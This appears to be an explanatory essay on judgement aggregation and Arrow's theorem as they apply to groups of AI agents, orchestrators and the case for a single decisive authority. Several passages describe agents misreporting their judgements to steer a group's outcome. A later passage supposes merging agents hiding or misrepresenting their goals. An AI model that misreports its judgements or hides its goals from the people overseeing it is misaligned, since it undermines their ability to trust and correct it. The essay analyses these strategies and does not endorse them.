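Agents can gain by misreporting their judgements under all of these methods except a vote on the conclusion alone. Suppose the group votes on the premises, and agent 3 wants to stop the release. If it submits agent 2's judgements, "If p, then q" loses by two votes to one, and the group concludes that the change is unsafe. Agent 3 gets the conclusion it believes, but the group has also rejected tests that agent 3 trusts. According to List, a rule prevents such manipulation exactly when it decides each statement separately and extra support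 for a statement never causes the group to reject it.

Other escapes keep separate votes but give up something else:

- *Require more than two-thirds of the votes.* For these three statements, the group's accepted judgements are then always consistent. With only three agents, however, this means unanimity, and in the example the group accepts nothing.
- *Rely on agreement.* Majority voting is consistent if the agents can be placed in a line so that, for each statement, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of agents, the majority then agrees with the middle agent on everything. No designer can guarantee that the agents will line up in this way.
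- *Appoint an authority.* One agent's judgements become the group's. List and Pettit think it more realistic to give someone the power to decide only when the group's judgements conflict, with a right of appeal. They compare this to the role of company directors.

Agents could also report probabilities. If each agent's probabilities are coherent, so are the averages, even though the group averages each statement separately. In the example, if the agents are certain of their judgements, the averages are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for "if p, then q" and 1/3 for q, which are coherent. But a release decision is yes or no, and if the group accepts every statement with a probability above one half, the contradiction returns.

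Restricting the agents to claims about what must or may be true does not avoid the impossibility either. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, study statements built from a single claim using "necessarily" and "possibly", interpreted over a ring of possible situations. Each statement means that the claim holds throughout some block of situations, and the blocks overlap. With ten situations and blocks of four, for example, an agent that accepts the claim for situations 1 to 4 and 4 to 7 must also accept it for situations 2 to 5.

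With these connections, any rule that respects unanimity, treats acceptance and rejection alike, and always gives complete and consistent judgements must have a dictator. Voting in a fixed order avoids a dictator, and Nagai and Ono give fast algorithms for it.

### Estimates of connected quantities

Similar problems arise when agents estimate numbers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. The experts agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

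| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures satisfy the equation, but the group's medians and averages do not. The median output per worker multiplied by the median number of workers is 2,756 billion, not 2,900 billion. The averages multiply to 3,090 billion, not 3,016 billion.

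Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 shows that a different rule would not solve the problem without some other sacrifice. It covers any set of questions on which three or more answers can conflict even though leaving out any one of them removes the conflict. GDP and its two factors fit this description, as do the three statements about the software. For such questions, no rule can combine universality (their name for universal domain), collective rationality and anonymity with all three of these conditions:

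- *Pairwise neutrality*: if the group splits into two camps, each united behind one set of judgements, then the same camp wins if they exchange their sets.
- *Issuewise independence*: the group's answer to a question depends only on the agents' answers to that question.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity*: if an agent switches to the group's judgements, the group's judgements stay the same.

The median violates only collective rationality, while averaging also violates reinforcement monotonicity. If half the agents answer 10 and half answer 20, the average is 15, but an agent that switches from 10 to 15 raises the average above 15. Adopting the complete set of answers that most agents submitted keeps the group consistent but violates issuewise independence.

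Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the most open to challenge. It seems reasonable for the group's GDP estimate to take account of what the experts think about output per worker. The reason to keep these conditions is that, by Theorem 2, a rule must satisfy both if it accepts every consistent profile and no agent can manipulate it. An agent manipulates the rule if, by misreporting, it moves the group's answer to some question towards its own sincere answer. Under averaging, expert 1, whose sincere estimate of output per worker is 116 thousand, could report 155 thousand and raise the average from 103 thousand to 116 thousand. The same exaggeration would leave the median at 106 thousand.

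Theorem 3 combines these results. For the same kind of connected questions, every rule that satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality gives some agent an opportunity to manipulate it. Whether the agent takes that opportunity depends on what it knows about the other reports and whether it cares about being truthful.

The median still gives consistent results if the agents can be ranked so that each one's answers are at least as high as the previous one's on every question. The same agent is then in the middle on every question, and the median matches all of that agent's answers. The three experts cannot be ranked this way, because expert 1 gives a higher output per worker than expert 2 but a lower number of workers.

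The group can also take medians only for the premises and calculate the rest. Starting with output per worker and the number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. Starting with the number of workers and GDP gives an output per worker of about 111,500 euros instead of 106,000. This method works best when it is clear which quantities determine the others, which may not be the case in a complex system such as the climate.

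### Condorcet's jury theorem

A group's judgements can be consistent and still be wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns their accuracy. Suppose the agents answer one yes-or-no question, and each has the same chance of being correct, which is above one half. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake does not affect the chance of another's. Then, among groups with an odd number of agents, larger groups are more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

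For five agents that are each right 70% of the time, the calculation is:

| Agents who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.7⁵ = 16.8% |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0% |
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9% |
| At least three | 83.7% |

With 11 such agents the majority is right 92.2% of the time, and with 21 it is right 97.4% of the time. The effect reverses if the agents are worse than chance. Five agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time.

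Disagreement also becomes more common as the group grows. In the five-agent example, at least one agent disagrees with the others 83% of the time. With seven agents, the chance of some disagreement is 91.7%, above the 87.4% chance that the majority is right. Fujie (2026) shows in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that in large enough groups, disagreement is more likely than a correct majority whenever the advisers' accuracy is below 80%. A split among AI advisers therefore does not by itself mean that something has gone wrong.

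The theorem extends to numbers. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and that their median guess was 1,207 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List's Theorem 4 gives conditions under which, as the group grows, the median becomes more accurate on every question and its chance of being exactly right approaches 100%. The agents must be independent, equally reliable and competent. An agent is competent if it is more likely than not to avoid overestimating the true value, and also more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. A competent agent can still rarely give the exact answer.

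Under these assumptions, larger groups are also less likely to contradict themselves, because the truths they find are consistent. But Dietrich and List call the assumptions very unrealistic. Unequal reliability is fairly easy to allow for, since it can be enough for the agents to be competent on average. Shared errors are a bigger problem, because agents may have talked to one another or relied on the same evidence, and some evidence misleads everyone who sees it.

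Theorem 5 therefore makes weaker assumptions. The agents need to be independent only given all the common influences on them, and they need only a tendency to be competent. Misleading situations may occur, as long as a given level of competence above one half is at least as likely as the corresponding level below it. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100%.

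Suppose, for example, that all the agents read the same documentation. It is sound on 80% of questions, where each agent is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right only 30% of the time. A single agent is then right 62% of the time, and a majority of five is right 70.2% of the time. Adding agents cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

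Dietrich and List mention AI only briefly, noting that judgement aggregation arises when the inputs of several AI agents need to be combined. Their point about common causes applies to AI agents, which can share a model, a prompt and a set of documents. Discussion can make the agents' judgements more dependent on one another. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that groups of language-model agents playing a word-matching game sometimes settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured.

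### How a truth changes what makes a rule good

When agents are trying to establish a fact, equal votes are useful only if they make the answer more accurate. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and four others are right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority of the five is right 78.6% of the time, so following the best agent alone is better. If the two possible answers were equally likely at the start, the best agent is right 64% of the time even when the other four all disagree with it.

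Accuracy is another basis for choosing between voting on premises and voting on a conclusion. Suppose a change is safe exactly when it passed its tests and the tests covered every risk. Five agents judge each condition independently and are right 70% of the time. The table gives the probability that the group reaches the right verdict.

| Facts | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
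| Both conditions hold | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| Only one holds | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| Neither holds | 97.3% | 99.4% |

Voting on the conclusion is more cautious than voting on the premises, because an agent votes against release if it doubts either condition. It is therefore better at blocking unsafe changes, while voting on the premises is better at approving safe ones. The better method depends on how often changes are unsafe and how much harm a bad release would do compared with an unnecessary delay, not on fairness between the agents.

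### When a group of agents is itself an agent

List argues that some groups are agents in their own right. In the October 2026 interview with Franklin and Rachman, he said that any agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public space does not qualify, however complex its movements, but a suitably organised company can.

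A group needs beliefs of its own to act on, so it matters how it combines its members' judgements. In *Collective Wisdom*, List calls anything that has beliefs or judgements a "proto-agent", whether or not it also has goals. A group can become one if it has a procedure for forming collective judgements, such as voting or deliberation. List assesses those judgements by whether they match the facts and whether they are coherent. The three software reviewers could be accurate on most questions and still form incoherent collective judgements if they vote on each statement separately.

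A group's judgements also need to be coherent over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers the rest of its budget in September, it must either accept what those decisions imply or revise them. A team of AI agents that votes on one task at a time faces the same difficulty and needs a record of its past decisions to deal with it.

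Under List's conditions, five models that vote on the answer to a mathematics problem are at most a proto-agent, because the vote gives them a joint judgement but no goal. A team with a shared objective, a common record of what it has learned and tools for acting on it comes much closer to being an agent. Such a team does not need one member whose judgements always prevail. If the employees in the pay example voted on the premises, for instance, the group would support a sacrifice that every one of them opposes.

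List thinks group agency also bears on who is responsible when something goes wrong. When a company causes harm that nobody can trace to a particular employee, manager or director, the law can hold the company itself liable and make it pay compensation. List told Franklin and Rachman that AI systems may create similar gaps in responsibility, but that it is unclear how to penalise them. A court can seize a company's assets, but a group of AI agents may own nothing.

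## The case for one decisive authority

In papers published from 1996 to 1999, the engineer George Hazelrigg argued from Arrow's theorem that a design team can choose rationally only if it follows the preferences of one decision-maker. Broniatowski (2017), in *Do design decisions depend on "dictators"?*, sets out this view and argues against it.

Two writers who apply Arrow's theorem to AI do not conclude that one model should rule. Tillmann concludes only that no procedure is optimal. According to *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Mishra uses Arrow's theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen to argue that training on human ratings cannot align one model with everyone's values. Mishra concludes that developers should build smaller models for narrower groups of like-minded users. The strongest case for giving one agent or body the last word therefore has to combine steps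 from several authors, some of whom oppose that conclusion.

### 1. Elimination

The simplest argument removes every kind of rule but one:

1. The agents have at least three options, and their rule must work for every profile.
2. The result must always be an ordering.
3. The rule must satisfy weak Pareto and IIA.
4. By Arrow's theorem, only a rule with a dictator meets these requirements.
5. Meeting them matters more than avoiding a dictator.

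The group should therefore adopt a rule with a dictator.

In software, IIA also saves work, because the system can compare two plans without asking the agents about the others.

Arrow came close to stating the argument without its last premise. *Voting failure*, a chapter of Gary Miller's 1992 book *Managerial Dilemmas*, opens with Arrow's remark that if we cannot compare different people's utilities, the only satisfactory methods of combining a wide range of individual rankings are "either imposed or dictatorial". An imposed result is fixed regardless of what people prefer. But Arrow included non-dictatorship among his own conditions, so he was describing a conflict between values, not recommending a dictator.

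Hazelrigg accepted the last premise. He made the project manager responsible for stating what a design should maximise and for rewarding engineers who pursued it. An operator could do much the same with AI agents by giving them all one objective. Broniatowski replies that, strictly speaking, the theorem requires only that the group's preferences match one individual's, not that anyone literally dictates them.

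Hazelrigg also claimed, too strongly, that virtually all groups have cyclic preferences. If three agents rank three plans at random without ties, there are 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles, and majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of them, or about 5.6%. Cycles become very common when agents rank a large number of options at random, but real rankings are rarely random. In Broniatowski's simulations, even a little shared understanding of how the options relate made cycles much rarer, and slightly stronger restrictions kept their probability at or below 5%.

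### 2. Coherence matters more than fairness among tools

The elimination argument needs a reason to give up non-dictatorship instead of some other condition. One possible reason is that the agents are tools:

1. A group with cyclic preferences can lose money through a series of exchanges, each of which it prefers to make.
2. The owner of a group of agents has good reason to prevent such losses.
3. Agents that belong to one owner and have no interests of their own have no claim to an equal say.
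4. Without such a claim, there is little reason to object to a dictator among them.

Hazelrigg illustrated the first premise with fruit. Someone who prefers a pear to an apple, an orange to a pear, and an apple to an orange would pay a penny each time to trade for the fruit they prefer. If they start with an apple, after three trades they have the apple back and three fewer pennies, and the cycle can repeat forever.

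The same thing can happen with the three plans. Suppose they are contracts with cloud computing suppliers, and switching between them costs €100, too little to change any agent's ranking. The company starts with x.

| Proposed switch | Agents in favour | Agent against | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x to z | 2 and 3 | 1 | €100 |
| From z to y | 1 and 2 | 3 | €200 |
| From y to x | 1 and 3 | 2 | €300 |

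The company is back with x and has lost €300. Every agent would have preferred to keep x and the money, even though each voted for two of the three switches. If the company had always followed agent 1, it would have stayed with x.

The example shows a real danger for agents that vote again whenever a supplier makes an offer. But the company could also prevent the loss by limiting how often the agents may reopen a decision, so the example does not show that a dictator is necessary. Hazelrigg answers that the group cannot stop trading without denying its own preferences. That objection matters less if the preferences are the output of a voting procedure and the owner only wants a reasonable contract.

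The argument fails when agents act for different principals, because overruling an agent then means overruling a person. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes the relationship between agent and principal in terms from Thomas Hobbes. The representative who acts is the "actor", the person who gave permission is the "author", and any agreement the actor makes within that permission binds the author. If a rule always follows Alice's agent, Bob is bound by decisions he cannot influence.

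People may not notice that such an arrangement treats them badly. Baronchelli cites a part of Anthropic's Project Deal in which some participants had a stronger model as their agent and others a weaker one. Those with the stronger model earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet both groups gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an authority treats all principals fairly.

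The argument would also fail if the agents had morally important interests of their own, because overruling an agent could then wrong it.

Even for tools, choosing one decision-maker may not produce coherent decisions. The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that several design criteria can create the same problem as several people. An orchestrator comparing options on cost, speed and reliability might find that x beats y on two of the three criteria, y beats z on two, and z beats x on two. If it decides by counting criteria, its preferences form a cycle. Broniatowski replies that physical laws often link such criteria, which limits the rankings that can occur. Making an aircraft faster, for example, usually involves a trade-off with mass.

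### 3. Somebody decides anyway

A group that refuses to appoint an authority may still have one without realising it:

1. When majorities cycle, the order of the votes determines the result.
2. Some person or program sets that order.
3. Whoever sets it therefore has the power to decide.
4. It is easier to hold an authority to account when everyone knows who it is.

On this view, the group should name its authority openly.

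In the three-plan cycle, the plan that enters last wins if the agents vote sincerely. Agents that know one another's rankings may look ahead to the second vote. This changes which plan wins under each voting order, but the order still determines the winner.

| First vote | Second vote | Result of sincere voting | Result if the agents look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | winner or z | z | y |
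| y or z | winner or x | x | z |
| z or x | winner or y | y | x |

In the first row, agent 1 prefers x to y. But if x wins the first vote, it will lose to z, agent 1's last choice. Agent 1 therefore does better to vote for y, which can beat z. An orchestrator that wants plan y can still get it by putting y last if the agents vote sincerely, or by using the order in the first row if they look ahead.

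Dividing the options into groups gives an orchestrator similar power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a procedure that the economist Charles Plott studied in 1973, in which a group chooses from smaller sets of options, then chooses among the winners. Suppose an orchestrator first asks the agents to compare x with y and y with z. The winners are x and y, and x wins the final vote. If it starts by comparing x with z and y with z, the winners are z and y, and y wins. An orchestrator might divide a long list of plans this way just to save time, and nobody would realise that the division had determined the result.

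In the second edition of his book, Arrow gave a reason for requiring transitivity, which is that without it the final choice can depend on the order in which options are compared. A dictator's ranking is transitive, so reordering the comparisons cannot change the dictator's choice.

The first three premises are sound when there is a cycle, but the case for an open authority depends on a judgement about accountability. Baronchelli gives a reason to value accountability by asking whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach a person with the authority to put things right. An official with known powers is easier to question, correct or replace than the unknown author of a scheduling program.

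Still, the argument supports only an authority much weaker than a dictator. If one plan beats each of the others by a majority, it wins a sincere vote in any order, so whoever sets the order cannot change the result, whereas a dictator would control every decision. A group could instead name an authority that acts only when the votes form a cycle, much as List and Pettit suggested for conflicting judgements. The group could also draw the voting order by lot, which would give each of the three plans the same chance of winning.

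### 4. Other rules do not last

The first three arguments treat the rule as fixed. If the agents can change it, there is another argument for a dictator:

1. The agents can vote to replace their own voting rule.
2. Each agent supports whichever rule gives it the best chance of getting its way.
3. Over time, such votes remove every rule except dictatorship.

A group that tries to avoid a dictator will then get one anyway, so it might do better to choose a good one at the start.

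*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) proves the third premise under certain assumptions, but treats the result as a danger and looks for ways to avoid it. The paper's main application is to DAOs, organisations whose members vote through software on a blockchain. In the model, at least three voters decide yes-or-no motions. They do not know what future motions will be, but share a belief about how likely each pattern of votes is. Each voter judges a voting rule by the probability that its decisions will match that voter's own preferences.

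The group also uses its current rule to decide whether to replace that rule. Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if no alternative from the class under consideration can win such a vote. In the basic model, voters compare only the current rule with the proposed one, ignoring any changes that might follow.

Suppose five agents decide by simple majority. Each is equally likely to support or oppose a future motion, independently of the others. The table shows how often the decision would match each agent's preference under four rules.

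| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agents 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all five | 68.75% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| Majority of agents 1, 2 and 3 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Agent 1 or 2 can pass a motion alone | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent 1 decides | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agents 1, 2 and 3 all gain from excluding the other two, and they have enough votes to do it. Agents 1 and 2 can then exclude agent 3. They neither gain nor lose from this, but if both happen to vote for it, it passes by two votes to one. After that, agent 1 can pass a motion alone, and uses this power to become the dictator.

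Gafni's Theorem 5 generalises the example to all rules under which unanimous votes prevail and extra support never defeats a motion. If voters are equally likely to be for or against each future motion, independently of one another, and if indifferent voters may vote for a change, only dictatorship is self-maintaining of these rules.

Gafni defends the assumption about indifferent voters for the long term, because over enough time any way of breaking a tie may occur. But if indifferent voters always keep the existing rule, the process in the example stops when agents 1, 2 and 3 are in control. Gafni proves that, with this change, three kinds of rule are stable whatever belief the voters share: dictatorship, majority voting among three particular voters, and rule by one voter who has a veto but needs the support of at least one voter from a given set. Ordinary majority voting is therefore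 stable in a group of exactly three agents.

An earlier result connects stability with Arrow's theorem more directly. In 2000, the economist Semih Koray asked which voting rules would always choose themselves if voters ranked the rules by the options each would choose. As Gafni explains, for rules that are neutral and respect unanimity, this requirement is equivalent to IIA. With at least three options, Arrow's theorem then leaves only dictatorship.

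*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) reaches a more encouraging conclusion. In its model, a rule is the number of votes needed to approve a change. If the number of voters is odd and all are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is the only stable rule, because each voter is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller one and so wants the larger side to win. In the five-agent example, raising the requirement from three votes to four would reduce every agent's chance of getting its way from 68.75% to 62.5%.

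The main difference is that Barbera and Jackson consider only anonymous rules, so agents 1, 2 and 3 cannot propose a rule that gives them power by name. They can only change the number of votes required, which affects everyone in the same way. Barbera and Jackson also assume that indifferent voters do not support a change.

However, anonymity does not always make majority voting stable. Barbera and Jackson describe five voters, three of whom have a 1/2 chance of favouring change, while the other two have chances of 3/8 and 3/16. No matter how many votes the rule requires, the voters who prefer some other number are numerous enough to change it. A group can solve this problem by requiring a different number of votes to amend the rule than to make ordinary decisions. Some combination of the two numbers is always stable.

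Gafni finds several other conditions under which a group can avoid a dictator:

- *Favourable beliefs.* For every rule that gives voters weights and requires more than half of the total weight, there is some shared belief about future motions that makes the rule self-maintaining.
- *Foresight.* Agent 2 should refuse to help exclude agent 3 if it expects agent 1 to seize control next. Gafni computed the stable weighted voting rules for groups of three to five voters who look ahead in this way. With four or five voters, some additional rules became stable that gave the group better results overall.
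- *Unanimity for changes to the rule.* Simple majority with an odd number of voters is stable if everyone must agree to replace it. On each motion it satisfies the larger side, so no other rule can give every voter a better chance of winning.
- *A shared interest in the right answer.* By Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger group of competent voters is more accurate. The members of a small ruling group may therefore benefit from admitting others.

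Requiring unanimity for amendments gives less protection than it seems to. Gafni warns that a group also uses its ordinary voting rule to decide budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and that whoever controls these may be able to make the amendment rule meaningless.

Gafni models voters who care partly about their share of the group's resources and partly about whether its decisions are correct. If only accuracy matters and the number of voters is odd, the only stable arrangement is for everyone to vote. If only resources matter, power ends up with one or two voters. When both matter, several arrangements can be stable. For example, when resources have a weight of 60% and each voter is right 60% of the time, a committee of 217, a very small group and a dictatorship are all stable, so where the group ends up depends on where it starts.

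A smaller group can be stable when its members have better judgement, because a few accurate voters gain little from consulting more people. Gafni notes that if AI improves voters' decisions, a much smaller elite may be stable. The same reasoning applies to a team of highly accurate AI agents.

There is some evidence of concentrated power in practice. Gafni cites a study of four large DAOs (Uniswap, Lido, Aave and Compound) in which the three or four largest holders of voting tokens could decide almost every vote if they agreed. But people can trade these tokens, which Gafni's model does not include, so the concentration may have other causes.

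For AI agents, the first premise is often the easiest to reject, because an owner can fix the voting rule in software that the agents have no permission to change. The argument is more relevant to agents that serve different principals and can change their own rules, but a dictator is hardest to justify in those groups.

### 5. Agents need an authority to coordinate

The last argument concerns cooperation and does not depend on Arrow's theorem:

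1. Agents that decide separately can all end up worse off than they would under a joint plan.
2. They cannot always trust one another to keep to such a plan.
3. An authority with enough power can choose a plan and enforce it.

Hobbes made the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people with no common power over them live in distrust and conflict, and should therefore authorise a sovereign to decide for them all. *Voting failure* retells a smaller example from the economist Steven Cheung, about workers who pulled barges along canals in China before the revolution. Each worker was tempted to let the others do the pulling, so the group earned less than it could have. So the workers chose one of themselves to supervise them and whip anyone who did not pull hard enough.

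Automated systems can also fail for lack of coordination. Baronchelli recounts how, in 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that each set the price of a biology textbook based on the other's price. The price eventually reached $23,698,655.93. Neither seller wanted this result, and anyone with authority over both programs could have stopped it.

Baronchelli nevertheless rejects Hobbes's solution for agents with different owners. He expects a few platforms to each govern their own agents tightly, like a sovereign, while nobody has the power to settle disputes between platforms. The problem Hobbes wanted to solve would therefore remain between the platforms. Baronchelli prefers an arrangement like the one in markets, where different institutions have different powers.

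In forum debates about AI alignment, some people argue that agents that can bargain with one another should merge into a single agent. Suppose Alice's agent controls one decision and Bob's agent controls another. Each can raise its own utility by 1 unit, but doing so lowers the other's by 5. If both do this, each ends up with −4. A merged agent that weighted both utilities equally would do neither, leaving both at 0.

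The general argument is that agents should not accept a bargain if another would make one of them better off and none worse off. If the agents can use lotteries, any bargain that passes this test maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. A single agent that always maximises that sum will act consistently, whereas agents that keep separate powers may work against each other, especially if they must act before they can communicate.

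Critics of this argument reply that a fixed weighted sum can be a poor way to share things. If Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to the amount they get, and providing it takes the same resources for either of them, the merged agent gives all of it to the person with the greater weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between dividing the cake equally and giving it all to Alice. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would then have a reason to break the agreement.

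Once one agent has all the power, the others also need some assurance that it will keep taking their interests into account. Supporters of merging suggest that the agents could build a successor together, inspect its code and then transfer their resources to it. This works best if the agents' goals are written out explicitly. If the goals are instead encoded in neural networks that nobody can read, each agent could misrepresent what it wants, and none could be sure what the successor would do.

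The argument supports having a single decision-maker, but not a dictator in Arrow's sense, which would always follow one original agent's preferences. Even if merging succeeds, the merged agent can favour Alice on one decision and Bob on another. It also uses cardinal information, which Arrow excluded.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could make central control more efficient. When local decisions depend on one another, a headquarters can coordinate ten managers through ten links, while the managers would need 90 links to coordinate directly, counting each direction separately. In the paper's model, central ownership is more efficient whenever λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which joint direction increases the productivity of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that productivity that the manager would keep when working without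 headquarters. If α is 0.2, any λ above 1.6 is enough. The economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning in 1945 because much of the necessary knowledge is dispersed, quickly out of date or hard to put into words. If only a café's manager can know what the neighbourhood likes, in the model it is more efficient for that manager to own the café's equipment, since ownership gives the manager more reason to learn. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to weaken Hayek's objection by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can use, and by processing far more of it than a human planner could. But their model measures success by total output, so it supports central control within one company better than it supports a single authority over principals who want different things.

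## The objection that a decisive authority does not follow

Non-dictatorship is one of Arrow's own conditions. His theorem shows that every rule must break at least one of them, but it gives no reason to break that one. The elimination argument arrives at a dictator only because it holds all the other conditions fixed. By equally valid reasoning, a group that insists on weak Pareto and non-dictatorship has to break IIA if it also insists on transitivity, or accept that some profiles will not produce an ordering if it insists on IIA instead.

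To choose between them, a group needs a further premise about how much each condition matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and recognised that it is sometimes undesirable to satisfy them all. In *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006), the political scientist Keith Dowding thinks the theorem alone cannot justify dictatorship.

A decisive authority can do more harm than the cycles it prevents. With three agents, three plans and no ties, majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 profiles. A rule that always copies agent 1 never produces a cycle, but in 114 of the 216 profiles it overrules both other agents on at least one pair of plans. This may do no harm if the agents are one company's tools and agent 1 has the best judgement. But if the agents act for three members of a family, overruling two of them in 114 profiles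 is much worse than 12 cycles that a coin toss could settle.

### An orchestrator is also an aggregation rule

Suppose the group appoints an orchestrator that receives the three agents' rankings and issues its own. If its ranking depends on theirs, the orchestrator is applying an aggregation rule, even if nobody has written the rule down, so Arrow's theorem applies to that rule.

The table compares three orchestrators. The first always copies agent 1's ranking. The second gives a plan two points for each agent that ranks it first and one for each that ranks it second, and breaks ties in the order x, y, z. The third uses its own fixed ranking and ignores the agents.

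| Orchestrator | Three-plan cycle | Same, but agent 2 swaps y and z | All agents rank z over y over x | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies agent 1 | x, y, z | x, y, z | z, y, x | Non-dictatorship |
| Adds up points | x, y, z | z, x, y | z, y, x | IIA |
| Ignores the agents | x, y, z | x, y, z | x, y, z | Weak Pareto |

All three give the same answer to the original cycle, so nobody could tell them apart by that decision alone. Their answers differ when the rankings change.

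When agent 2 swaps y and z, no agent changes its ranking of x and z. Yet the orchestrator that adds up points now ranks z above x instead of below it, which violates IIA. The swap also helps agent 2, because its true second choice, z, now wins instead of its true last choice, x.

A more sophisticated way of combining the agents' preferences would not solve the problem. In the original cycle, an orchestrator that ranks x above z sides with agent 1 against both of the others. By the proof of Arrow's theorem, if it also satisfies weak Pareto and IIA and always produces an ordering, it must side with agent 1 on every pair in every profile. People often want a central decision-maker because it can judge each case on its merits, but an orchestrator that sides with agent 1 in one case and with agent 3 against agent 1 in another must violate one of those conditions.

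An orchestrator might also read the agents' arguments or look up the costs of each plan, so identical rankings could lead to different decisions on different occasions. But if everything else stays the same, including the documents, the prompt and any random numbers the orchestrator uses, its decision is a function of the rankings, and the theorem applies to that function. The extra information may well improve the decision, but it cannot make the theorem's conditions compatible.

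The orchestrator that ignores the agents avoids this difficulty by ranking x over y over z even when all three agents prefer the reverse. This violates weak Pareto, and Arrow called such a ranking imposed. None of the three agents is a dictator, because the ranking does not depend on their preferences. If we instead count the orchestrator as a fourth member of the group, it is a dictator in Arrow's sense and satisfies weak Pareto, since the group can never be unanimous against it. But if the agents represent a family, the family still gets x when every member prefers z.

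Courts face the same difficulty when they weigh several criteria. Patty and Penn's *Social Choice and Legitimacy* describes two US Supreme Court cases, from 1986 and 2004, about electoral districts that one party had drawn to its own advantage. In 2004 the justices all agreed that this practice, when severe, was incompatible with democratic principles. Across the two cases, justices and litigants proposed six standards for identifying such districts, but none won a majority. Four justices concluded in 2004 that courts could not decide such claims. The Court's authority to settle the question did not give it a way to combine the criteria.

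### What Arrow's dictator is

Arrow's definition of a dictator requires only that the same agent's strict preferences always prevail. The agent need not coerce anyone, be competent, have any right to decide or even know about its position. If a scheduler always copies the first ranking in a folder, and agent 1's file always comes first, agent 1 is a dictator even if it is the worst-informed member of the group.

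When some profiles cannot occur, a dictator may have no influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three that decides by majority vote. He always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting nearest, so he always has an ally and always wins. He therefore meets the definition of a dictator, though he only follows other people. An AI agent that always agreed with one of its two colleagues would be in the same position. With an unrestricted domain this can't happen, because the dictator must also prevail in profiles where every other agent disagrees.

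Conversely, an agent can have great power without being a dictator. *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (Patty and Penn, 2015) notes in a footnote that a rule can always put one voter's favourite first and still satisfy non-dictatorship. With three plans, for example, a rule could put agent 1's favourite first and rank the other two by majority vote. If only one plan can go ahead, agent 1 always gets its favourite. But it is not a dictator, because the other agents can outvote it on which plan comes second.

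In *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?* (2023), the computer scientist Jeffrey Uhlmann develops the point about the gap between the formal and ordinary meanings of "dictator" by comparing Arrow's theorem to a logic puzzle about a pub. In any pub with customers, there is at least one person such that, if that person is drinking, everyone is drinking. This is trivially true, although it sounds as if one customer controls the rest. If everyone is drinking, any customer fits the description. Otherwise, anyone who is not drinking fits it, because the "if" part is false for that person.

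Uhlmann argues that Arrow's dictator is a similar illusion, a voter who may match the result "by chance". On this view, a voting system that meets Arrow's other conditions can be fair as long as voters are free to express their true preferences.

Uhlmann is right that Arrow's definition does not involve coercion, but the claim about chance depends on confusing some agent matching the result in each profile with the same agent matching it in every profile. For example, the ranking from the orchestrator that adds up points matches agent 1's in the original cycle, agent 3's after agent 2 changes its ranking, and everyone's in the last profile. No agent matches all three times, so there is no dictator.

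Arrow's theorem concerns an agent whose strict preferences prevail in every profile. *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* (Ingham 2018) makes this explicit in its formal statement, which rules out any such agent. The rule determines who such an agent is before anyone votes. Uhlmann's interpretation in effect omits the second step of Bonifacio's proof, which shows that the rule follows the same agent in every profile.

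The absence of coercion does not make such a rule fair either. Three family members could tell a trip planner what they want, without any pressure, and the planner could still follow the same person's preferences every time. The other two would have good reason to object.

### Riker and Mackie on the will of the people

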